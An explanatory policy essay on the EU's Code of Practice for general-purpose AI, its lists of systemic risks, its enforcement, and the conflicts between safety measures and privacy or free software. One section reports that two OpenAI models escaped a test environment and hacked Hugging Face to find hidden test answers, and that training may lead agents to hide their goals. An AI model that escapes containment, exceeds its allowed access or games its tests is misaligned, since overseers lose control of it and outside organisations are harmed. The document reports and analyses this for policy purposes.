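### The list from draft to draft

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code, with comments from about 1,000 companies, academics and civil-society groups. Nine of the experts were responsible for the chapter on safety and security. Its three chairs included Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who had campaigned there for internet freedom and against exports of surveillance technology.

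The first draft, of November 2024, had a main list of systemic risks and a secondary list of "additional" ones. The main list began with cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, included loss of control, and ended with "large-scale illegal discrimination". It omitted privacy. CDT Europe, the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, called these priorities "backwards", saying they put speculative risks ahead of harms that models were already causing. It found loss of control poorly defined and saw no clear evidence that models added much to the danger of cyber attacks or biological weapons.

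CDT Europe wanted the drafters to add invasions of privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people made without their consent. It also wanted to strike "large-scale" and "illegal" from the entry on discrimination, because the first might let companies overlook small minorities and the second might let them overlook bias that the law doesn't yet clearly cover, such as bias against poor people. On remedies, it warned that a company that tries to stop its model from manipulating people may also stop it from helping with ordinary election campaigns, since they try to persuade people too.

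The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept discrimination on the main list, but the drafters warned that they might still change passages they had left alone. The third draft, of March 2025, moved discrimination to the secondary list, which became optional. Four risks were now compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The optional list also covered privacy, free expression, child abuse material, the environment and democratic processes. Rights harms were not the only ones demoted, since major accidents and attacks on critical infrastructure were on the optional list too.

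The change affected more than the assessment itself. For each compulsory risk, a company had to define levels of danger, including one it would consider unacceptable, but it could skip this step for optional risks. Outside assessors had to check only the risks the company had identified. The draft also made the narrow reading an instruction by requiring companies to select an optional risk only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

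### The drafters' reasons and CDT Europe's reply

The drafters thought harms to rights mostly arise downstream, when somebody builds a model into a product and uses it on particular people. They wrote that these harms were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety plans that many companies already had. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the draft spoke of reducing the demands on companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation.

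Digital-rights groups had made a similar downstream argument in their 2021 statement on the AI Act. But they wanted to add duties for users, whereas the drafters used the argument to lighten developers' duties.

CDT Europe responded a week after the third draft appeared with *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), which goes through the laws that were supposed to fill the gap. To illustrate its argument, suppose a small company builds a careers adviser on a large developer's model, and the adviser tells women to ask for lower salaries than men.

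The rest of the AI Act would probably do little about this. Most of its protections apply to finished systems, and a careers adviser that makes no decisions about anyone is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even if it did, the small company would have to address only risks it could reasonably reduce through its own design or by giving users better technical information. The bias comes from the model, which the company can't retrain. The Code also wouldn't require the developer to tell the company how it had checked the training data for bias.

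The GDPR covers personal data, so it protects people's privacy more than it protects them from bad advice. CDT Europe accepts that the GDPR applies to many models but says that how it applies in practice is still unsettled. In December 2024 the EU's data protection authorities decided that regulators must judge case by case whether a model still contains personal data, and they left developers to choose among possible safeguards.

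The Digital Services Act does require assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The careers adviser is neither, and the requirement does not cover a developer that runs no such service. The Digital Markets Act applies to a few "gatekeepers", companies that control important platforms, and does not require them to assess effects on fundamental rights.

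The reply is strongest on the AI Act, and it became stronger when lawmakers postponed most of the high-risk duties in 2026. It is weakest on privacy, because the GDPR already binds developers directly. Uncertainty about how the GDPR applies is a reason for regulators to clarify it, which they could do without the Code.

CDT Europe also argued that discrimination belongs on the list even under the narrow reading. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers, which makes the harm partly a product of scale. The drafters could reply that smaller models are prejudiced too, so the harm isn't specific to the most advanced ones. But they don't seem to have applied that test very strictly, since manipulation stayed on the compulsory list even though smaller models can also manipulate people.

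### Who signed the letters

On 25 March 2025 the lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act objected in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The signatories, from several parties, included Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the law, and a representative of the Spanish government, which had negotiated for the member states. They defended the broad reading and said they had never meant to make assessing rights risks voluntary. Their stated intent carries political weight, but judges start from the text that Parliament and the member states adopted.

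In a second letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning*, organisations and individual experts complained that companies would no longer have to investigate which risks their models posed and could choose from a list instead. They also objected to building on the industry's existing safety plans. They wrote that only one of the plans the drafters had cited made a serious attempt to address human rights or child abuse material.

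AI safety and digital-rights groups both signed, which doesn't fit the story of two camps. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the dangers of advanced AI, signed alongside the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which defends civic freedoms. CDT Europe signed too, as did the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. Bengio, one of the best-known AI safety researchers, was a chair of the group whose draft the signatories were criticising.

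The coalition was possible because the signatories asked to add rights and the protection of children to the compulsory list, and didn't ask to remove loss of control. The Future Society would have found it much harder to sign CDT Europe's comments on the first draft. The safety groups also had their own reasons to object, since a company that chooses which risks to identify limits what outside assessors will check.

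EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, noyb and the Future of Life Institute did not sign the letter. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, because organisations often miss a letter or prefer to write their own. Still, the letter shows cooperation only between particular organisations, which doesn't establish an alliance between the two fields.

The third draft is the clearest case so far in which rights harms lost their place in a European text while catastrophic risks kept theirs. It supports part of the distraction argument. Companies' existing safety plans drew on AI safety research, and this probably influenced which risks stayed on the list. But the letter's signatories feared that the list was shortened because the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". If they were right, the drafters would have had to cut something even if nobody had warned about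 extinction.

### What the final Code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), published on 10 July, no longer treats risks to rights as optional. A company that signs must always include the four named risks when it identifies systemic risks. It must also list other risks that its model could pose. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, the company must base this list on types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights and to society.

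For this second list, the company has to consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and anything relevant that the AI Office or the EU's scientific advisers have told it. It then examines the nature and source of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. A rights risk on the list then goes through the same steps as the four named risks. The company describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must reduce the risk and assess it again.

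A company must therefore consider discrimination but can conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model. The Code already classifies loss of control as a systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting also kept to the narrow reading. They wrote on the day the Code was published that the "core component" of the definition is that a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They asked the Commission to say so in its enforcement priorities, and expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the Code's safety and security chapter.

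If the Code's appendix on risks is unclear, companies are supposed to interpret it in light of Article 3(65), so a dispute about which risks the appendix covers becomes a dispute about that article's definition of systemic risk, which people already disagree about.

Other parts of the chapter also come from the safety field's thinking. A company that has defined levels of danger for a risk must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached. It may express this as a probability distribution and draw on surveys of forecasts. AlgorithmWatch distrusts such estimates as a basis for policy, but here they give a regulator some warning of what a company expects to build.

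Reactions to the Code were mixed on every side. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Benifei said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and companies had won important concessions. He and four other members of Parliament complained that the Commission had allowed late changes that weakened risk assessment and removed elements of public transparency. They said that most companies had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament wasn't consulted. An industry association still thought the Code was too prescriptive.

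WITNESS, a human rights organisation, had criticised the third draft of the Code. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it welcomed the clearer approach to systemic risk and the coverage of threats to democracy and human rights, but remained concerned that private interests had counted for more than civil society's requests.

### An agent breaks out before enforcement begins

The companies' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed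 €9 billion.

The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit responsible for evaluating the most advanced models then had 36 people. In May, five members of Parliament had warned the Commission that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The Code's chairs had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone, and Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but not how many would join the unit.

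Days before the powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this "from a corporate blog".

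The incident involved two of the Code's four named risks, cyber attacks and loss of control, and weakened CDT Europe's 2024 objection that there was little evidence for either. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which gives as the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it said that stopping this incident didn't guarantee that people could control more capable agents. Bengio also co-chairs the panel, so it is not a fully independent check on the list of risks he helped to write.

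#### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the possibility of a recall.

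In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) explains that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, states that the companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether this had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed.

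The Act may not cover such incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the tests. Under the Code, companies should manage systemic risks during development too, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law. The exemption may matter less for one of OpenAI's two models, Sol, which was already the company's flagship. For unreleased models, a broad exemption would leave out the stage that many AI safety researchers worry about most. CDT Europe's earlier complaint was about a gap after release, when a model's bias passes into other companies' products.

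#### Where rights fit into enforcement

When enforcement began, the Commission still listed "threats to fundamental rights" among the systemic risks, beside the four named ones. But the questions it has described publicly are mostly about security, outside evaluation, monitoring of model use, and escapes. This focus may simply reflect the summer's events, since any regulator would have had to ask about an agent that had just hacked another company.

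The scientific panel gives a hint of the AI Office's longer-term priorities. The European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the panel, which can formally alert the office to systemic risks. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long studied existential risk at Cambridge, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, has led The Future Society. People who worry about the effective altruists in the AI Office will notice those names. The panel also includes Michèle Finck, a scholar of data protection law, and Halldóra Mogensen, a former member of Iceland's parliament for the Pirate Party. At its November meeting, the panel planned work on each of the four named risks. Discrimination and privacy would presumably come under "socio-technical risks", which are grouped with manipulation.

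A digital-rights group doesn't have to wait for the panel, because it can now use the AI Office's public complaint tool to argue that a company wrongly decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model. The office would then have to take a position on the two readings, or explain why it didn't need to. The group would have trouble finding out what the company decided, though. Companies that have signed the Code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their plan for managing risks, but the public has no right to see it.

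## Safety measures that conflict with privacy and free software

EDRi and its members could agree that every danger on the Code of Practice's compulsory list is real and still oppose much of what AI safety researchers would do about it. Someone who fears that a chatbot will help a terrorist design a pathogen may want companies to monitor what users ask, vet their customers and keep the parameters of strong models secret, and governments to track the chips that train those models. Few safety researchers would defend all four measures in every form, but each gives a company or a government a power that digital-rights groups have spent years trying to limit.

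### Chat control

Much of the distrust comes from a dispute over message scanning that did not start with AI safety. In May 2022, the European Commission originally proposed searching private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, for child abuse material. Messaging services can't read encrypted messages, so the search would have had to take place on the phone before encryption, a method called client-side scanning. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) recounts how Parliament rejected this and how the member states did too after years of negotiation.

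The dispute then moved to voluntary scanning. A temporary exemption from EU privacy rules lets companies choose to search unencrypted messages, without giving the people who write them a choice. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo scan messages this way. On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exemption (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and it lapsed in April. By the end of July it was back in force until April 2028, after what Cyprus Mail's *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (2026) calls "Byzantine-like procedures". The revived rules exclude end-to-end encrypted services. France consented to them but complained that the exclusion was worded very broadly (Council of the EU, 2026).

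As of 2 December, negotiators had not agreed on permanent rules, and their last scheduled meeting is on 8 December. Parliament wants to allow searches only of particular suspects, with a judge's approval, and only for images that investigators already know. At least nine governments want companies to be free to look for new images and grooming as well, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a draft, leaked on 1 December, in which the Irish Council presidency would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association fears that this would let companies scan messages on the device after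 all.

Supporters of scanning have a serious case. The conservative EPP Group, whose member Javier Zarzalejos leads Parliament's work on the file, says that up to 99 per cent of reports of abuse material came from companies' voluntary searches, and that as many as 55,000 reports a day were lost while the exemption had lapsed. Although a report is not a confirmed crime, police would certainly miss some crimes if they lost most of their reports.

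EDRi, the Chaos Computer Club and others reply with concerns about everyone else's messages. EDRi's letter *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages* (2026) cites Microsoft's results for 2023, when the company found 32,000 illegal items among 11.7 billion. That is about 0.00027 per cent (the letter mistakenly gives a figure a hundred times smaller). Such rarity matters little when software compares pictures with a list of known ones, because that method makes few errors, but it matters a great deal when software has to judge whether a new picture or a conversation is criminal. If a program wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless items, it would raise about 1.2 million false alarms across Microsoft's 11.7 billion items. Even if it also caught all 32,000 illegal items, 97 per cent of its alarms would be false.

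Better software could weaken that argument, but not the other one. Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’* quotes a September 2025 open letter in which more than 500 scientists wrote that on-device detection, however engineers build it, "inherently undermines" the purpose of end-to-end encryption.

Campaigners have seen a temporary exemption return after Parliament voted it down, and a promise about encryption come back into question within months. So when someone proposes monitoring chatbots for only the rarest and worst kinds of misuse, campaigners have reason to ask what else the system will be used to detect in five years.

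### Reading what people ask a chatbot

AI companies already monitor their users. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account and a human reviewer examined it. OpenAI banned the user but saw no credible, imminent plan of violence and did not tell the police. Eight months later, Canadian police allege, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report that account. The banned user had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the user's name became public. This is the best argument for identity checks, which would make it harder for banned users to sign up again.

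A system like this could also catch someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Such a person might spread the questions over many chats so that no single answer looks dangerous. A model that checks each request separately would miss the pattern.

More flexible criteria flag more people who were never going to hurt anyone. In April 2026 an armed police unit arrested a man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, according to Particle News. He had a psychiatric history and was later hospitalised against his will, so it is hard to say whether this was a false alarm or a useful one. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that a woman in Florida, whose threats against a sheriff's office Anthropic had passed to the police,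 said she used AI like a "diary".

Single cases can't settle how well the monitoring works, and the legal scholar Theodore Christakis found that the companies' criteria, number of reports and error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. His *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) also describes how stored conversations can be disclosed even if no safety team was interested in them. A New York court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million such conversations to its opponents in a copyright case. In another case, reported in heise's *Precedent*, American investigators knew a few harmless prompts that a suspect had typed, and used them to obtain his name, address, payment data and other chats from OpenAI.

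The American digital-rights organisation EFF (2025) wants companies to make less data available to the police, insist on a warrant, fight bulk orders in court and publish how many demands they receive. These measures would limit what the state can take from a company, but not what the company chooses to report to the state.

In May 2026, Meta introduced a more private WhatsApp mode that processes chats with its AI inside sealed hardware, so that Meta can't read them. The model can still refuse to explain how to make a pathogen, but nobody can notice a pattern over several weeks or warn the police about another attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge. For threats like this, no design avoids the choice between privacy and intervention. Identity checks are easier to make less intrusive. Cryptographers have developed credentials that let people prove they hold only one account without revealing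 who they are, and a company could use these to enforce a ban without collecting passports.

### Releasing a model's weights

People can avoid this monitoring by running a model on their own computer. They need a model with open weights, meaning that its developer has released the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify. The developer can't see or control how these copies are used, which protects users' privacy but worries safety researchers. Users can remove the model's safeguards with a modest amount of further training, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account. If researchers discover a year later that the model is good at designing pathogens, the developer can't recall the copies that thousands of people already have.

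How much danger a release adds depends on what people could already do without it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of the open models already available. OpenAI was testing its own product, but this is the right experiment because it imitates what an attacker would do.

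The comparison has a weakness, however, because small increases in danger from one model to the next can each look harmless but add up to a large one. The result is also weak evidence about models of 2026. In June, Anthropic released the unguarded Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of defenders because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Anyone could remove the safeguards from an open model of the same strength. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. With a gap that short, secrecy gives defenders a little time to repair their software but achieves little else.

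Free-software advocates answer with three arguments. The first, scrutiny, should be the easiest for the safety field to accept, because outside researchers can examine an open model's parameters without asking its maker's permission, and a good deal of alignment research depends on this. The second is independence, which has become a more concrete concern in Europe. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an American government order restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, whereas no government can withdraw a model already stored on a European university's servers. The third is that open weights spread power. Anyone who worries about AI-enabled coups has a reason to want more than a handful of people to hold capable models, though that helps only if the others also have enough chips to run them.

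During the negotiations on the AI Act, the FSFE asked lawmakers to regulate companies that deploy AI and exempt developers of free software. The final Act exempts these developers only in part. Those who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models that pose systemic risk aren't exempt, so open ones face the same duties as closed ones. Some of those duties are awkward for developers of open models, because they can't see who is misusing a model after they release its weights.

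Many models that companies advertise as open would not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences whose terms depend on how many users a company has, and Meta's Llama licence requires companies with very large numbers of users to ask for permission. The Llama 4 licence also withholds the rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. Models with these restrictions do not meet the FSFE's definition of free software, which requires the four freedoms.

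A promising compromise is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues did this for several small models by filtering out texts useful for biological weapons. The models performed as well as before on unrelated tasks and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing biology. They could still use such information if somebody supplied it in the prompt, and nobody knows whether the method works for much larger models, which might infer what they were never shown. Filtering would do little to prevent hacking, because attacking software takes the same knowledge as writing it well. Still, a filtered model could be released under a free licence with no restrictions on its users, which most safety measures don't allow.

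### Tracking chips and training runs

Supporters of regulation tend to start with computing power because it is the most visible ingredient of AI. Data and ideas are easy to copy and share, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building with its own power supply, and very few companies can make the chips. Governments that want to enforce testing rules, or the halt that PauseAI demands, could find out who owns large numbers of chips and what those owners are training.

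The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 training operations, is a mild case of this conflict. A chip that performs 4×10^14 operations a second, roughly what a good data-centre chip of 2023 achieves in practice, would take about 800 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would take about a month and, at $2 per chip per hour, cost around $14 million, before salaries and failed attempts. The threshold therefore doesn't affect hobbyists, and hardly any university could reach it.

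That comfort may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI once estimated for language models, then after four years a developer needs only a sixty-fourth as much. In about six weeks, a hundred of the same chips could then train a model as capable as one that used to take 10^25 operations, and the Act's presumption would not apply to it. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies will exceed the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. A fixed threshold therefore ends up covering firms that pose little danger and missing small ones that might be dangerous.

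The Commission can adjust the threshold, but lowering it changes who is subject to the law. A single chip would reach 10^22 operations in less than ten months. A draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in November 2025 would ban training above 10^24 operations, monitor training above 10^22, and make owners register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost less than some houses. Anyone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that it is getting cheaper to build, has reason to regulate more than the large companies. For a free-software advocate, such rules regulate owning a computer as well as industry.

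Some proposals would build enforcement into the chip itself. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, and some researchers have suggested chips that need a licence to keep working in large clusters. Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, warned against this kind of device in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* in 2002. The industry was then promoting "trusted computing", in which a computer contains cryptographic keys that its owner can't read. Film studios and software companies could use these keys to decide which programs would run and which files would open. Stallman called it "treacherous computing" because the machine would obey those companies instead of its owner.

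A licensed AI chip closely fits Stallman's description. Anyone who holds or steals the keys could also switch off the computers of a newspaper or a whole country. But Stallman was defending people against large companies, and the owner of 10,000 AI chips is generally a large company. La Quadrature du Net, which wants a moratorium on large data centres, has no obvious reason to shield them from inspectors. It also matters whom the locked hardware restrains. WhatsApp's sealed mode uses similar technology to protect users by keeping Meta out.

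Governments could do most of the tracking without changing the chips. Manufacturers would report large sales, data centres above a high size threshold would declare their big training runs, and inspectors would compare those declarations with the data centres' electricity bills. This system would miss smuggled chips and small clusters. Supporters of a worldwide halt would find these gaps unacceptable, but people who want the leading companies to test their models could probably accept them.

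### Strong models for approved customers

In November 2026 Anthropic released "the same underlying model" under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Everyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. If a company can't tell from a request whether a user wants to repair a security flaw or exploit it, it has to check who the user is.

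The alternative, blocking everybody, also has drawbacks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". The safeguards used to be even clumsier. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that an update would cut interventions in medical and biology questions by 85 per cent, which suggests that many harmless questions had triggered them.

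Anthropic decides who qualifies for its programme for security professionals, which since October has had three tiers, with fewer blocks and stricter identity checks at each higher tier. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work, but that only organisations can get the tier for testing systems by attacking them. All participants must let Anthropic retain their data. Before October, Mythos 5.1 was open only to some vetted organisations in the United States. In June, the US commerce secretary cleared the return of Mythos 5 to "trusted" defenders. A European hospital that wants the best tool for protecting its network therefore depends on the judgement of an American company and possibly of an American minister.

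The Chaos Computer Club is a good test case for such a scheme. In 2011 it took apart the German police's spyware without being asked to. As a registered association, the club could apply for the higher tier, but it would have to tell a company what it was working on and leave a record of unrepaired flaws on that company's servers. Criminals may only have to wait for an open model with similar capabilities.

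Anthropic could easily publish its criteria, give reasons when it refuses someone, and delete the data sooner. Deciding who should hear appeals is harder. A public cybersecurity agency, unlike a company, would have to justify its decisions under administrative law. But a government would be deciding who may look for security flaws in its own software, and the club would be unlikely to see that as an improvement. A panel of independent security researchers might satisfy both sides if Anthropic agreed to follow its decisions.

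### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom takes the argument for monitoring much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home from sand, glass and a microwave oven. Among billions of people, a few would have done it, and cities could not have survived.

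Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and some people want to cause destruction. The remedy for the home-made bomb would be preventive policing that could intercept almost anyone trying to build one. Bostrom's example is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive, with faces and bodies blurred, and alerts human officers if someone seems to be building a weapon.

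Critics often quote Bostrom's "freedom tag" without his caveats. The name is sarcastic, and he does not recommend introducing the device. He considers the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, although he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He claims only that a vulnerable world would give people one reason for surveillance and stronger global government, which they would have to weigh against the reasons on the other side. He lists several of those, including that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority control everyone's life. He writes that even building it for emergencies would be risky, because somebody might turn it on. He suggests designs in which several independent parties must consent before anyone sees the data, and officials see only what they need for a decision.

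These safeguards wouldn't satisfy the judges of the 1983 census case, who worried that people stop doing some things when they can't tell who is watching. The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different objection in 2008, in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that totalitarian states have tended to weaken when leaders died or when citizens could compare their lives with those of freer neighbours. A world government with very good surveillance might avoid both dangers and last for a thousand years, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who also study existential risk, complained in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that proponents of the field's dominant approach advocate dangerous remedies.

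Chat control also raises the problem of false positives. If one person in ten million were planning an attack, that would be 800 of the world's eight billion people. If a system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, officers would visit eight million innocent people.

Vitalik Buterin, the Future of Life Institute's largest donor, prefers to make the world less vulnerable. In a 2023 essay, he argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air against epidemics and more secure software, because they protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. Digital-rights groups could support nearly all of that. Bostrom would answer that for some attacks, such as his hypothetical bomb made from sand, no defence may arrive in time.

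For AI, the most practical reply is that the danger is currently concentrated in a few places. A government that wants to prevent loss of control has to watch a small number of companies and their data centres rather than everyone, and the people inside those companies have a much weaker claim to privacy than a teenager writing to a friend. This reply depends on dangerous models remaining expensive to train. If someone could train one in a basement with 16 chips, people who now want to inspect only the laboratories would have to choose between Bostrom's remedy, mass surveillance, and Buterin's, defensive technology.

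## Where the two sides have campaigned together and where they could

Many people on both sides could support a policy of inspecting a few large AI companies while leaving everyone else's messages alone. They would probably have to campaign together to win it, which they have seldom done. The researchers whose work each side draws on are also fairly separate.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, the academic field that studies bias, fairness and accountability. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those with words typical of either field, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They then mapped the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had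 written a paper together.

One co-authorship study found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations among AI safety and AI ethics researchers stayed within one field. Its figures for each field imply that, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers and 17 were between one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have been between one of each.

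Roytburg and Miller also call the contact between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains linking the two fields. But when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so it mostly reflects how prolific authors connect everybody in the network. The fields also overlap, since half of the authors in the network had used terms from both. Roytburg and Miller don't compare them with another pair of neighbouring fields, where people presumably also write mostly with colleagues who share their subject.

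The study is weak evidence about campaigners. noyb files complaints and the Chaos Computer Club takes software apart, and neither activity requires publishing a conference paper. The study also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much AI safety work appears. Writing a paper together takes months, whereas two organisations can agree to sign a letter in an afternoon.

### Shared problems without a shared worldview

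In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish three ways to bring the fields together. Bridging communities means creating institutional and social links, for example through joint doctoral programmes. Bridging worldviews means connecting the moral and political values behind each field, such as AlgorithmWatch's insistence on rights and the longtermists' concern for future lives. Bridging problems only requires finding a question that both fields need answered, and people can work on it for different reasons.

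Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that the two fields should work on problems they share. They doubt that bridging the communities or their worldviews is always possible, because the fields have different priorities and funders. They also doubt that it is always desirable, because forcing the fields together could weaken research that does better separately.

A study of 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. The model classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 59 papers seriously worked on a joint problem, while 32 attacked the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, but the shares were only 1.5 and 0.3 per cent.

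The label "disengaged" sounds more hostile than it is, because the category includes technical papers on noisy data, where there was little reason to mention the other field. The exact counts are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model, and they then changed some of their scores after reading the reasons it gave.

Their argument that the two fields share problems rests more on examples than on these counts. Methods for making a language model less toxic can bias it against marginalised groups, so an ethics team might later object to a filter that a safety team installed. Researchers in both fields also doubt that common tests of AI models measure what they are supposed to measure. A campaigner who thinks extinction from AI is absurd and a researcher who expects it can both want to know what a company has shown when it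 says its model passed a test.

### Who signed what

Campaigners from the two sides can share a demand, and the letters they sign show how often they do. AlgorithmWatch helped to draft a 2021 statement on the AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was the only organisation known for AI safety that signed it. Other signatories included Human Rights Watch and groups that defend migrants and disabled people.

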